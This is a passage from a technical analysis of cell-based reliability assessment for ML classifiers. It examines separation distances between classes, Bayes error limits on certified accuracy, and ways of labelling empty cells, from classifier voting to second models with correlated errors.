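Because of how the assessor chose the cells, the dataset that supplied $D_n$ would contain no cross-boundary cells even if the classes touched. Their absence is therefore not evidence of a gap between the classes.

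A dataset can have a gap between differently labelled images even when the labels are meaningless. When Yang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.231 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10. Both distances are more than twice the usual radii, so the randomly labelled datasets would pass the usual check for separation, because the images are far apart. The true labels give larger distances, so some of the gap comes from the classes. The larger radii that Dong and colleagues used make the check harder to pass by accident. The random MNIST labels fail at their radius of 0.3, but the random CIFAR-10 labels still pass at 0.1 if the test is whether the ball around a labelled image contains no image with a different label.

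The data from Yang and colleagues contain a further sign that the smallest observed distance had not reached the true separation distance. In all four datasets, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image was larger than the smallest distance between two training images (0.224 against 0.180 for Restricted ImageNet). There are about 13 times as many pairs within the Restricted ImageNet training set as between the test and training sets, and a search through more pairs tends to find a closer one. If both searches had found the true separation distance, the two figures would be equal. Four comparisons are weak evidence, though, and for CIFAR-10 the difference is small (0.220 against 0.212).

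### Two ways the distance can behave as data grow

Suppose first that there is a real gap of width $\delta$ between the classes and that inputs occur right up to its edges. As the sample grows, it will contain pairs of points on opposite sides of the gap whose distance gets closer and closer to $\delta$, so $D_n$ falls towards $\delta$ and levels off there.

Now suppose that there is no gap. The true label changes at a smooth boundary, and inputs occur on both sides of it. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions. For two points to have different labels and be within a small distance $t$ of each other, one of them must lie within $t$ of the boundary, which has a probability proportional to $t$. The other must then fall in a small region about $t$ wide in each dimension, which has a probability proportional to $t^d$. A sample of $n$ points has about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of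 such close pairs is proportional to

$$n^2\, t^{\,d+1}$$

The smallest distance in the sample is roughly the $t$ at which this number reaches 1, so

$$D_n \propto n^{-2/(d+1)}$$

In two dimensions the exponent is −2/3, so ten times the data cuts the smallest distance by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6.

For the unit square, the constant is easy to work out too. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly and a straight boundary runs parallel to one side. If distance means the largest difference in either coordinate, the expected number of differently labelled pairs within $t$ is about $n^2t^3$. The table gives the median smallest distance with no gap and with a gap of 0.004:

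| Points | No gap | Gap of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0117 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0052 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0041 |

Zhao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.004013 in the running example. About 3,300 evenly spread points would typically produce the same distance if there were no gap between the classes. A distance of 0.004 is therefore no evidence of a gap unless the sample is much larger than 3,300 points, though this doesn't show that the classes touch.

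### Plotting distance against sample size

An assessor can look for a gap by taking random subsets of the labelled data, measuring the smallest distance between points of different classes in each, and plotting that distance against subset size on logarithmic axes. In two dimensions, classes that touch along a smooth boundary give a straight line with a slope of −2/3. If there is a real gap, the line flattens as the subsets grow.

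One subset of each size isn't enough, because the smallest distance depends on a single pair of points and varies a lot by chance. In the no-gap square, the top tenth of distances are at least 2.8 times as large as the bottom tenth, across samples of the same size. Averaging over many subsets smooths the curve, but it helps least at the largest sizes, where the curve matters most, because large subsets overlap heavily and the full dataset gives only one value.

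If the line is still falling steadily, any gap must be narrower than the current $D_n$, so the assessor shouldn't use $D_n$ as the separation distance. A line that flattens is harder to interpret, because inputs may be rare near the boundary without being absent. If the density of inputs falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the same argument as before gives an exponent of $-2/(d+3)$. In two dimensions, ten times the data would then cut the distance by a factor of only about 2.5. Wrong labels can keep the distance falling even when the gap is real.

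Zhao and colleagues' two synthetic datasets allow a crude version of this comparison. The smallest distance between points of different classes was 0.004392 in the dataset they describe as sparse and 0.002001 in the one they describe as dense. They attribute the smaller distance to the denser data. If the sample had already revealed the task's true $\delta$, adding points wouldn't change the measured distance. In two dimensions with no gap between the classes, 3.25 times as many points would account for the whole difference. But the two datasets have different distributions, so their true separation distances may differ, and chance could easily produce a ratio of 2.2. An assessor would need to compare subsets of one dataset to tell whether density explains the difference.

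For images, the plot is nearly useless. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and by the formula with $d = 784$, ten times the data would reduce the smallest distance by 0.6%, so the curve looks flat whether or not there is a gap. Images don't vary freely in all their pixels, so the effective number of dimensions is probably much smaller, but nobody knows it precisely. Zhao and colleagues compressed MNIST images to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16. In spaces of that size, ten times the data would cut the distance by about 40% and 24% if there were no gap, which an assessor could hope to detect. But the result wouldn't show how far apart the original images are.

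### The cells on the boundary of the unit square

How much harm can a missing gap do? In the running example, the square has 250 × 250 cells. Suppose the true label changes along a straight line parallel to one side, with no gap, and the line doesn't coincide with a grid line. It then crosses one cell in each of 250 rows, or 250 of the 62,500 cells. If inputs are spread evenly, 0.4% of them fall in those cells. (A slanted line can cross up to 499 cells.)

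Suppose the assessor labelled these cells as if they were pure and a verifier then proved that the output matches the label throughout each one. The model would record no failures there. If the assessor knew which cells the boundary crossed and conservatively counted every input in them as a failure, they would add

$$250 \times \frac{1}{62{,}500} = 0.004$$

to the pmi. The published estimate for the running example is 0.004891, so this correction alone is about four fifths of the whole estimate. If the boundary splits each crossed cell in half, the constant output is wrong on half of the inputs there, and the real addition is 0.002. That is still about 40% of the published figure. Both additions double if inputs are twice as common along the boundary as elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues do say that the boundary in their example runs through the busy middle of the square. How an assessor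 should weight such cells in general depends on the impurity of each one.

Smaller cells reduce the addition but don't remove it. With $k$ cells along each side, a straight boundary crosses $k$ of the $k^2$ cells, or a share of $1/k$. If the boundary halves each crossed cell, reducing the addition to 0.0001 takes 5,000 cells along each side, or 25 million in all. With 250 cells a side, the addition is 0.002, which an assessor can accept if the target pmi is 0.01 but not if it is 0.0001.

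New data would rarely reveal the problem. If the assessor chose the cells using 3,300 points and then labelled another 1,000, an average of four new points would fall in crossed cells. But a cell looks mixed only when it contains two points with different labels. If the boundary runs through the middle of the crossed cells, the chance of finding a mixed cell is about 11%.

Yang and colleagues' point that close pairs of different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets therefore offers little reassurance. The pmi depends on how many single inputs lie close to a boundary. In the unit square, 0.4% of inputs can lie in crossed cells even when a sample of thousands contains no mixed cell. A much better test would be to have the oracle label a second input drawn from the same cell as each data point, because this wouldn't rely on two data points falling in the same cell by chance.

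The reliability model's estimate of where inputs occur also conflicts with a gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate the operational profile by placing a bell curve with a width of 0.2 on every data point and adding the curves up. That width is 50 times the side of a cell, so the estimated profile would completely fill a gap of 0.004, and inputs would occur everywhere in the square. If every point in the square has a true label, inputs with different labels then occur arbitrarily close together, and no separation distance exists. An assessor who believes the gap exists should set the profile to zero inside it.

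### Inputs without a certain label

So far every input has had one true label, even right next to the boundary. In some tasks, the same input can belong to different classes on different occasions. Suppose an object counts as "too hot" when its actual temperature is 100 degrees or more, but the classifier sees only the reading of an imprecise sensor. Perhaps 60% of objects that read 99.9 are safe and 40% are too hot, so the best answer for that reading is "safe", even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

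The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which always gives the most likely class. With $p(k \mid x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $k$, it is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \max_k\, p(k \mid x)\right]$$

where the average is over the inputs that the system meets. No classifier can have a pmi below $\beta$. If a task has a Bayes error of 3%, a cell-based estimate of 0.5% must be wrong.

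Shrinking the cells eventually makes them pure if the classes are separate, but not where the classes overlap. There, the impurity of a shrinking cell around $x$ approaches the chance that $x$ has a label other than the assigned one. In the sensor example, a tiny cell around 99.9 still has an impurity of about 0.4 if its assigned label is "safe".

Whether a task has overlapping classes can depend on the choice of oracle, the source of the true labels. Two medical scans may be identical although one patient has a tumour and the other doesn't. If the true label comes from a biopsy, these identical scans get different labels. If it comes from a panel of doctors who see only the scan, and the panel always reaches the same verdict on the same scan, each scan has one label and the Bayes error is zero. Using the panel's labels would make the classifier look more reliable without helping the patient.

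### What Bayes error implies for certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, asked whether overlapping classes limit the certified accuracy that any classifier can reach. They first consider a strict form of robustness, in which the classifier must give the correct label to every input in the ball, including any that belong to other classes. No classifier can meet this requirement on an input that can have two labels, because one output can't match both. The share of inputs on which no classifier can be robust is therefore at least the share whose label is uncertain. The degree of uncertainty doesn't matter, so a photograph whose correct label is "cat" 99% of the time counts in full.

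They also show that for a task with $K$ classes this share is at least $\frac{K}{K-1}\beta$. With ten classes and a Bayes error $\beta$ of 5%, the share is at least about 5.6%. An input whose label is certain can also fail if its ball contains an input whose label is uncertain, so the share grows with the radius.

In their experiments on certified accuracy, Zhang and Sun use the ordinary definition, which compares every output in the ball with the seed's label. They spread the probability of each input evenly over its ball. The requirements on the classifier conflict where balls from different classes overlap, and Zhang and Sun use the extent of this overlap to calculate the highest certified accuracy any classifier could reach.

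The distribution is known exactly for Moons, an artificial task with two overlapping crescent-shaped classes. Its Bayes error is 8.54%, and at a radius of 0.15 the bound on certified accuracy is 85.72%. A trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), the calculated bound is 67.49%, while the best reported certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the CIFAR-10 bound is right, certified accuracy at that radius can rise by at most 4.65 percentage points from the 2023 figure.

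They then checked the outputs against the true labels of the neighbours by sampling many inputs from each ball. This tests label purity, which ordinary certified accuracy assumes. On Moons, the share of inputs that passed fell from 84.24% to practically zero, because almost every ball contains some inputs that could belong to the other class. It fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.78% to 41.66% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A ball fails if the output is wrong for even one neighbour, so these figures exaggerate the effect on a pmi, which would weight that neighbour by how often it occurs.

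The CIFAR-10 bound is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Yang and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 training set, images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, which is 27 times the radius that Zhang and Sun used. Balls of radius 2/255 around those images are far from touching, so the overlap must come from images between them that nobody has collected. Zhang and Sun estimated how common these images are by spreading the probability of each known image over its surroundings, much as Zhao and colleagues did for the operational profile. With 50,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, this estimate is mostly guesswork, and the spreading can create overlap between classes that are separate.

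Other researchers had already derived limits of this kind. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), Dohmatob, and also Pydi and Jog, proved that for two classes, the lowest possible error under small changes rises as the distributions of the classes come closer together. Yang and colleagues cite Pydi and Jog, among others, for the finding that on standard datasets this lowest error is zero at the usual radii. So the same kind of calculation gives no limit when it uses the collected images and a severe one when it uses an estimate of the images in between. The theorems are sound, so the disagreement is about whether the estimate is accurate.

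The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images show the same thing. They reached 99.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at radius 0.031, far above Zhang and Sun's upper bound of 67.49% at a smaller radius. This doesn't refute the bound, partly because an attack is weaker evidence than a proof, but mainly because the bound covers new inputs from the distribution and these networks were tested on images they had been trained on.

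*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) computes accuracy limits from the ambiguity of labels in finite data, without estimating a density. The limits are close to perfect accuracy for MNIST but noticeably lower for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Replacing the labels of 20% of the images with random ones lowered the limits for both datasets, and for MNIST the drop closely matched the drop in the accuracy of trained networks. The limits depend on which images are close under the chosen distance, a weakness they share with any measured gap, but they suggest that a task with clean classes, such as MNIST, is a poor guide to other tasks.

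Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relaxed the requirement and let a small share $\kappa$ of the outputs in a ball differ from the output at the seed. With $\kappa$ at 10%, the bound for the two image datasets rose by more than 27 percentage points and came close to the limit for ordinary accuracy. They also prove that a classifier that is optimal under this rule still has a constant output in a smaller ball around each input that passes. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, measured by the largest change in any of $n$ dimensions, the smaller radius is

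$$\varepsilon\left(1 - (2\kappa)^{1/n}\right)$$

In two dimensions with $\kappa = 0.1$, this radius is 0.55 times the original. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is about 0.0005 times the original, far too small for a useful cell. Still, the higher bound suggests that most of the loss in strict certified accuracy comes from tiny parts of the balls. These parts matter for a pmi only if inputs often fall in them.

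### How often people disagree about labels

Zhang and Sun use CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, as evidence that real images have uncertain labels. They report that more than a third of the images no longer had one fixed label. In reply to the separation view, they argue that real datasets may look well separated, but taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. Their example is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

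The figure of one third probably overstates how many images are ambiguous, because careless mistakes also cause disagreement. If 50 people label a perfectly clear photograph and each has a 1% chance of making a careless mistake, the chance that at least one disagrees with the others is 39%. An image that 49 people label "ship" and one labels "frog" is almost certainly a ship. A photograph with 26 votes for "cat" and 24 for "dog" is a much better candidate for an input without a certain label. The split of the votes therefore matters for impurity, but a count of images with any disagreement includes both images equally.

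Agreement between human labellers varies by task. People agreed almost completely on the unaltered MNIST digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study, but about one answer in eleven was wrong for the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs in Sharif and colleagues' study. An assessor can measure agreement on a particular task by having several people label a sample drawn from the operational profile. If the correct label is the one that most people would choose, their disagreement indicates how hard the images are but doesn't prove that a cell is impure. If the correct label is the kind of animal that was in front of the camera, frequent disagreement suggests that the classes overlap.

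### Objects that don't blend and quantities that do

Proponents of separation can reply that classes overlap or touch only in artificial examples. There is no continuous series of animals between cats and dogs, and Zhao and colleagues expect the true label of any physically meaningful input to stay the same within some distance of that input.

If identical digital inputs always have the same label, inputs with different labels are always some minimum distance apart, because digital values come in fixed steps. Each pixel of an ordinary image takes one of 256 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, at some pixel. Likewise, if a temperature sensor reports tenths of a degree, "safe" and "too hot" readings are at least 0.1 degrees apart. But a cell narrower than 0.1 degrees contains at most one possible reading, so the seed's label applies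 to no input except the seed. Assuming a separation distance is useful only when the distance is large enough for a cell to contain many possible inputs.

The claim about physical objects is most convincing for clear photographs of separate kinds of thing, and the measured distances support it there. But the classifier's inputs are images, and images of very different objects can be close together. If a dog and a cat are photographed from further and further away, both images eventually contain the same few brown pixels, and the gap between them closes even though the animals still differ. If the oracle is a human judge, the most distant photographs may have no true label and are then excluded from the calculation. If the oracle is the owner of the animals, the labels remain and the classes overlap.

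Many practical classes have no gap between them because they are defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity. If the limit is 100 degrees, 99.99 is safe and 100.01 is too hot. A system that checks from a photograph whether a customer is at least 18 has to give different answers the day before the customer's 18th birthday and on the birthday, though the face is practically the same. Collecting more data for such tasks will keep reducing the smallest distance between examples of different classes, so no cell size based on the dataset will remain small enough.

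When the input is the measured quantity itself, a threshold also makes the problem easy to fix. The assessor knows where the label changes and can put a cell edge at exactly 100 degrees, so every cell is pure even with no gap between the classes. This doesn't work for the age check, because the classifier's input is pixels and nobody knows which surface in the space of images separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

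## How cells without labelled data get their label

Even if a clear gap separates the classes and every cell is pure, the assessor needs to know each cell's label. A labelled data point inside the cell supplies it. Many small cells contain no labelled point, and Zhao and colleagues take the labels of these empty cells from the classifier they are assessing.

### Letting the classifier vote

They sample random points from the empty cell, run the classifier on them and treat the most common output as the cell's true label. Outputs that differ from this label count as failures, as they do in a cell with data. If the classifier outputs "red" for 970 of 1,000 points and "green" for the other 30, the label is "red" and the estimated failure rate is 0.03. Dong and colleagues keep this rule in the extended version.

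This measures how consistent the classifier is within the cell. To infer correctness from consistency, both papers assume that the classifier's accuracy is "better than a classifier doing random classifications in any given cell". With two classes, the classifier must then be right on more than half of every cell, so the most common output is the true label.

Suppose a pure cell in a two-class task, where the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the points. The larger group of outputs wins the vote and the smaller group counts as failures, so with enough samples the estimate is

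$$\hat{\lambda} = \min(e,\; 1-e)$$

| True error rate $e$ | Label chosen by the vote | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | correct | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | wrong | 0 |

Once $e$ passes 0.5, the estimate falls as the classifier gets worse, and a classifier that is wrong about every point in the cell gets the same estimate as a perfect one.

The last row matters most for verification. If a verifier proves that the output is constant across an empty cell, the vote returns that output as the label, so the estimated failure probability is 0 whatever the true value is. The true failure probability of a verified cell equals its impurity $h$, which is 1 in a pure cell if the vote chose the wrong label.

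In a pure cell, where every input has the same true label, a classifier with a constant output is right about all of the inputs or none of them, so its accuracy there is either 1 or 0. Assuming that it beats random guessing in the cell doesn't help, because that is the same as assuming that its output is correct.

### More than two classes

Suppose a classifier with ten classes outputs the true label, "cat", on 15% of a cell and "dog" on 40%, and spreads the remaining 45% over the other eight labels. It does better than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time, but the cell is labelled "dog" by vote because that is the most common output. The estimated failure probability is then 0.60, while the true one is 0.85.

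The vote gives the correct label only if the true label is the most common output, which is a stronger condition than beating chance. An accuracy of 15% could be enough if the errors were spread evenly, since each of the nine wrong labels would then get about 9.4% of the outputs. Only an accuracy above 50% guarantees that the true label is the most common.

For any number of classes, let $p_k$ be the share of the cell on which the classifier outputs label $k$, and let $y^*$ be the true label. Then

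$$1 - \max_k p_k \;\le\; 1 - p_{y^*}$$

The left side is the vote's estimate of the failure probability, and the right side is the true failure probability. Apart from sampling noise, the rule can therefore make a classifier look better than it is but never worse, so errors across many cells add up instead of cancelling.

### Mistakes that the vote hides

A classifier with high average accuracy can still do worse than chance in some cells, because its mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, and the true label changes at 0.500 along one side but the classifier's output changes at 0.508. With cells 0.004 wide, the classifier is wrong throughout two columns, or 500 cells, and the true pmi is 0.008. Every cell is pure and has a constant output, so the estimated pmi would be 0 if none of the cells had labelled data.

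Labelled points in the two columns would reveal some of these errors. But if the square held 3,300 evenly spread labelled points, only about 26 of the 500 cells would contain one, and the estimate would rise to just 0.0004.

The running example may be worse than this. The classifier misclassified 0.05% of its training points but 1.8% of the test points. Dong and colleagues describe the collected points as the training set. If those points also supply the cells' labels, the classifier does well in the cells with data because it has learned those points, and most of its mistakes are in empty cells.

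The published figures allow a rough check of the labels. According to the model, the outputs differ from the cells' labels for about 0.5% of inputs. If the test points follow the operational profile, the labels must be wrong for at least 1.3% of inputs, because an output that matches its cell's label is an error only if the label is wrong for that input. Wrong votes and impure cells could both contribute, and a small or unrepresentative test set could explain part of the gap.

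### How many of the 62,500 cells held data

Neither paper reports this number. A dataset of $n$ points can occupy at most $n$ cells, and when the points are spread evenly over $m$ cells, the expected number with data is about $m(1 - e^{-n/m})$. The challenge behind the running example supplied datasets of between 1,000 and 50,000 points, which gives this range:

| Data points | Cells with data | Share of cells that are empty |
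|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 990 | 98% |
| 3,300 | about 3,200 | 95% |
| 10,000 | about 9,200 | 85% |
| 50,000 | about 34,400 | 45% |

The points in the running example crowd together in the middle, which leaves more cells empty than an even spread would. So at least 45% of the cells probably depended on the vote for their label, and perhaps nearly all of them did.

The pmi depends on how often inputs land in empty cells. When the data are uneven, this frequency is lower than the share of cells that are empty. The assessor can estimate it with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of cells that hold exactly one data point by the total number of points. If 3,300 points leave 2,000 cells with exactly one point each, about 61% of future inputs will fall in cells that are empty now.

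### The case for the rule and its authors' warning

The model needs a rule for empty cells to produce a useful estimate. The cautious choice would be to set their failure probability to 1, as the model does for cells with conflicting labels. But if 61% of inputs fall in empty cells, the estimated pmi would then be at least 0.61 for any classifier.

The vote needs no labelled data. Dong and colleagues argue that it is usually right if the classifier performs fairly well overall, because misclassifications within an empty cell are then relatively rare. They add that most empty cells will stay empty forever, because few small cells of an image space contain a physically plausible picture, and a wrong label does no harm in a cell that no input reaches. This second argument is weaker in the unit square, where the smoothed operational profile gives every cell some weight.

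The rule is a reasonable first approximation when the target is loose. If votes are wrong for 1% of inputs, an assessor who only needs to show a pmi below 5% can tolerate the error. Siemens, which set the challenge, suggests a target of 0.1% or lower for safety-related uses and much lower targets for safety-critical ones. A 1% error is at least ten times the target for safety-related uses.

Both papers warn that the assumption is strong if the classifier does worse than random labelling in some regions of the input space. They call for a way to detect these "really bad failure regions", or for spending more of the budget on people to label them. Both use the vote "for now" and express the hope that later work on finding true labels will relax the assumption.

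For images, Dong and colleagues evaluate only balls around data points, so there are no empty cells to label by vote. They don't assess the space between the balls, so the weighted average over the sampled balls has to represent every input that falls there.

### Borrowing the label of the nearest data point

An assessor could instead give each empty cell the label of the nearest labelled point. The label is certain if the separation distance is known and the point is closer than that; otherwise it is a guess. Dong and colleagues use the separation distance in this way to label new test cases around a seed. With 3,300 evenly spread points and a separation distance of 0.004, about 19% of the unit square lies close enough to a labelled point for its label to be certain.

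The guessed label is correct at any position closer to its nearest labelled point than to the boundary. In this example, the median distance to the nearest labelled point is about 0.007, so wrong guesses occur mainly in a narrow band around the boundary. However, classifiers also tend to fail in that band.

Unlike the vote, this method can make a classifier look worse than it is, because a correct output counts as a failure if the neighbour's label is wrong. It can also hide errors, for example when a mislabelled training point causes the classifier and the neighbour rule to make the same mistake. For images, pixel distance is a poor way to choose the relevant labelled neighbour.

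### Asking people

Human labels come closest to the oracle, and for many image tasks they are the oracle. They don't help in the unit square, where a person can't tell from a point's coordinates whether it is red or green, and they are hard to get for cells full of unrecognisable images.

Human labelling is limited mainly by the number of labels it takes. Suppose an assessor draws inputs from the operational profile, keeps those that fall in empty cells and has people label them. If the vote matches the human label in all 300 cases, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the vote is wrong for less than about 1% of such inputs. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels without a mismatch. But 3,000 labelled inputs on which the classifier made no mistakes would support a pmi below 0.1% directly, without any cells. Human labelling therefore saves effort only if the assessor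 can aim it at the cells where the vote is most likely to be wrong.

People also mislabel cells. Even a small rate of wrong labels is a problem when checking a very reliable classifier, because a correct output on a mislabelled cell counts as a failure. Reference answers in other fields can contain errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested language models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough numerical estimates, and an audit flagged 5.5% of the items in its answer key as possible errors.

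### Simulating inputs whose label is known

A simulator can supply true labels because its operator decides what to put in the scene. In the Siemens challenge, one player similarly chooses a set of positions in the unit square and labels every point inside it red and every point outside it green. That player could label every pure cell correctly and identify the cells that the boundary crosses, which have no single true label. But the player who assesses the classifier sees only the sampled points.

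For physical systems, a simulator gives the right label for the simulated scene, but the simulated image may not fall in the cells that real images will occupy. Dong and colleagues list three conditions for relying on simulation: its fidelity is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing validates it. They trained their underwater vehicle on images of a large simulated pool and ran its missions in a simulated tank. Using two scenes guards against memorising one of them. But if the simulator draws gas tanks with an unrealistic sheen, the classifier could rely on the sheen in both scenes and fail at sea.

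### Asking a second model

A second classifier can label an empty cell cheaply, and the assessor then counts its disagreements with the first as failures. In a two-class task, let the first model be wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, the second on a share $g$, and both on a share $s$. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the estimated failure probability is

$$e + g - 2s$$

Suppose both models are wrong on 5% of inputs. The true failure probability of the first is then 0.05, but the estimate depends on how many errors they share:

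| Share of inputs that both get wrong | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent errors) | 0.095 |
| 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 4% | 0.02 |
| 5% (the same errors) | 0 |

Estimating a classifier's error rate from how often it disagrees with a second model gives nearly double the true rate if their errors are independent, so the estimate is cautious. If the models share most of their errors, the estimate is too low. Labelling a cell by a vote of the classifier's own outputs is the extreme case, because it compares the classifier with itself.

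Recent work on language models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Replacing the second model with a better one may therefore leave a larger share of the remaining errors hidden.

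*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Figures like 87% leave out the cases in which only one model fails, which are the cases a second model can help detect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the share of pairs with identical wrong answers among all pairs with at least one wrong answer. In the table row where both models fail on 4% of inputs, this share is two thirds. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always identical.

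In the study of Fermi questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 across four datasets, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Asking a second model is therefore a better check than asking the same model again, but the second model's answer is still far from independent. Unlike the 2025 study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than others. Possible explanations for the shared errors include similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key, though removing the suspect items changed little.

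These percentages come from language models answering questions, so they don't apply to image classifiers in small cells. The likely cause still applies, because two classifiers trained on the same images tend to lack the same examples.

A second model is more useful for deciding which cells people should label. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If people had correctly answered every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the final answers would have been wrong, against 15.7% for the majority vote. The amount of labelling this avoids depends on how often the models disagree, and the method misses errors that all the models share. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them (5.7%).

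## How much an impure cell adds to the failure probability

Some inputs in a cell may have a true label that differs from the cell's label, whichever method supplies it. The harm depends on how often the system receives those inputs, because the pmi is an average over the inputs received in use.

### Adding up the impurity of all cells

If a verifier has proved that the classifier outputs the assigned label throughout a cell, the cell's failure probability is its impurity. When this holds for every cell, the sum over the partition becomes

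$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, h_i = H$$

Here $h_i$ is the impurity of cell $i$. The total $H$ is the chance that the next input's true label differs from the one assigned to its cell. A cell that receives one input in a million and has an impurity of 0.5 adds 0.0000005 to $H$. A cell that receives one input in 100 and has an impurity of 0.01 adds 0.0001, which is 200 times as much.

The classifier may also depart from the assigned labels. If $A$ is the chance that it does so on the next input, the bounds for a single cell carry over to the whole partition:

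$$|A - H| \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; A + H$$

An assessor who has established that $A$ is at most 0.002 and $H$ at most 0.001 can claim a pmi of at most 0.003.

Weighting cells by how often inputs fall in them can greatly change the estimated failure probability. Zhao and colleagues assessed the 170,000 most common cells of compressed MNIST images. The plain average of the cells' estimated failure probabilities was 0.107, but weighting them by the operational profile gave 0.037. For CIFAR-10, the two figures were nearly equal (0.238 and 0.234). Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern and attributed it to the profiles, which were very uneven for MNIST and flatter for CIFAR-10.

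### How often the label changes in use

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately searched for changes that would make people read a digit differently. If one scanned digit in 100,000 looked like their altered digits, these would add at most 0.00001 to the pmi. That is 1% of a target pmi of 0.001, and an assessor could reasonably ignore it.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide by the first author of the original reliability model, gives a general version of this argument. It recommends measuring the probability that a random small change to the input alters the output, instead of asking whether any such change exists. Zhao argues that keeping this probability below an acceptable threshold is enough for a system that nobody is attacking. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) likewise distinguishes whether vulnerable inputs exist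 from how much of the data they make up.

Both works concern changes in the classifier's output. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that the output at a changed input equals the output at the original. The guide also says that earlier papers on the reliability model call the average of this quantity over all inputs "reliability". But those papers compare outputs with each cell's true label. The argument from rarity still applies to label changes, as long as the assessor measures how often the true label changes rather than how often the output does.

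Attackers weaken the argument because they choose inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If one cheque in 200 at a bank comes from a forger who writes a digit that people read as 1 and the classifier reads as 7, those cheques alone add 0.005 to the pmi. Such digits are invariance examples, so a proof of constant output does not protect against them. Past records are also a poor guide to how common these forgeries will be, because forgers will use the trick more once they know it works.

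Rare hazards are also hard to weigh, because the data contain few or none of them. When there are too many cells to assess, Zhao and colleagues suggest ranking them by probability and assessing the most common ones until these cover, say, 99% of inputs. The assessor then either counts every input in the remaining cells as a failure or gives those cells the average failure probability of the assessed ones. With the MNIST average of 0.037, the remaining 1% adds 0.01 to the estimated failure probability under the first option and 0.00037 under the second. The second option assumes that the classifier handles rare inputs as well as common ones, but ambiguous images are likely to be rare.

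*More Agents, More Reliable?* addresses a related problem for systems built from several language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the possible tasks into groups and gives each group a range of probabilities instead of a single one. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which a group that accounts for $m$ of $M$ logged inputs has a probability between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

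where $s$ sets how strongly the assessor's lack of knowledge counts. With 10,000 logged inputs, none of them in a certain group of cells, and $s = 2$, the group's probability lies between 0 and about 0.0002. If the classifier is wrong about everything in the group, it may add up to 0.0002 to the pmi. That is small against a target of 0.01 but twice a target of 0.0001.

The failure probability can also change when the mix of inputs changes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would get 87.3% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get 58.8%. According to the paper, these mixes are illustrations, not measurements of real use. Similarly, if a new scanner produces more grey strokes,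 more digits may fall in impure cells even if the impurity of each cell stays the same.

### Costly mistakes in a small average

Every misclassification counts equally toward the pmi. Zhao and colleagues note that if the points in the unit square are traffic lights, reading red as green is the safety-critical mistake. They count it together with reading green as red to keep the example short.

In a mixed cell with a constant output, the output determines which mistake occurs. The car stops at some green lights if the output is "red" and drives through some red lights if it is "green". The boundary cells that could add 0.002 to the pmi of the unit square would cause no dangerous mistakes if their output were "red", but all of the 0.002 would be dangerous if it were "green". An assessor can see the difference by adding up the impurity separately for each combination of assigned and true label.

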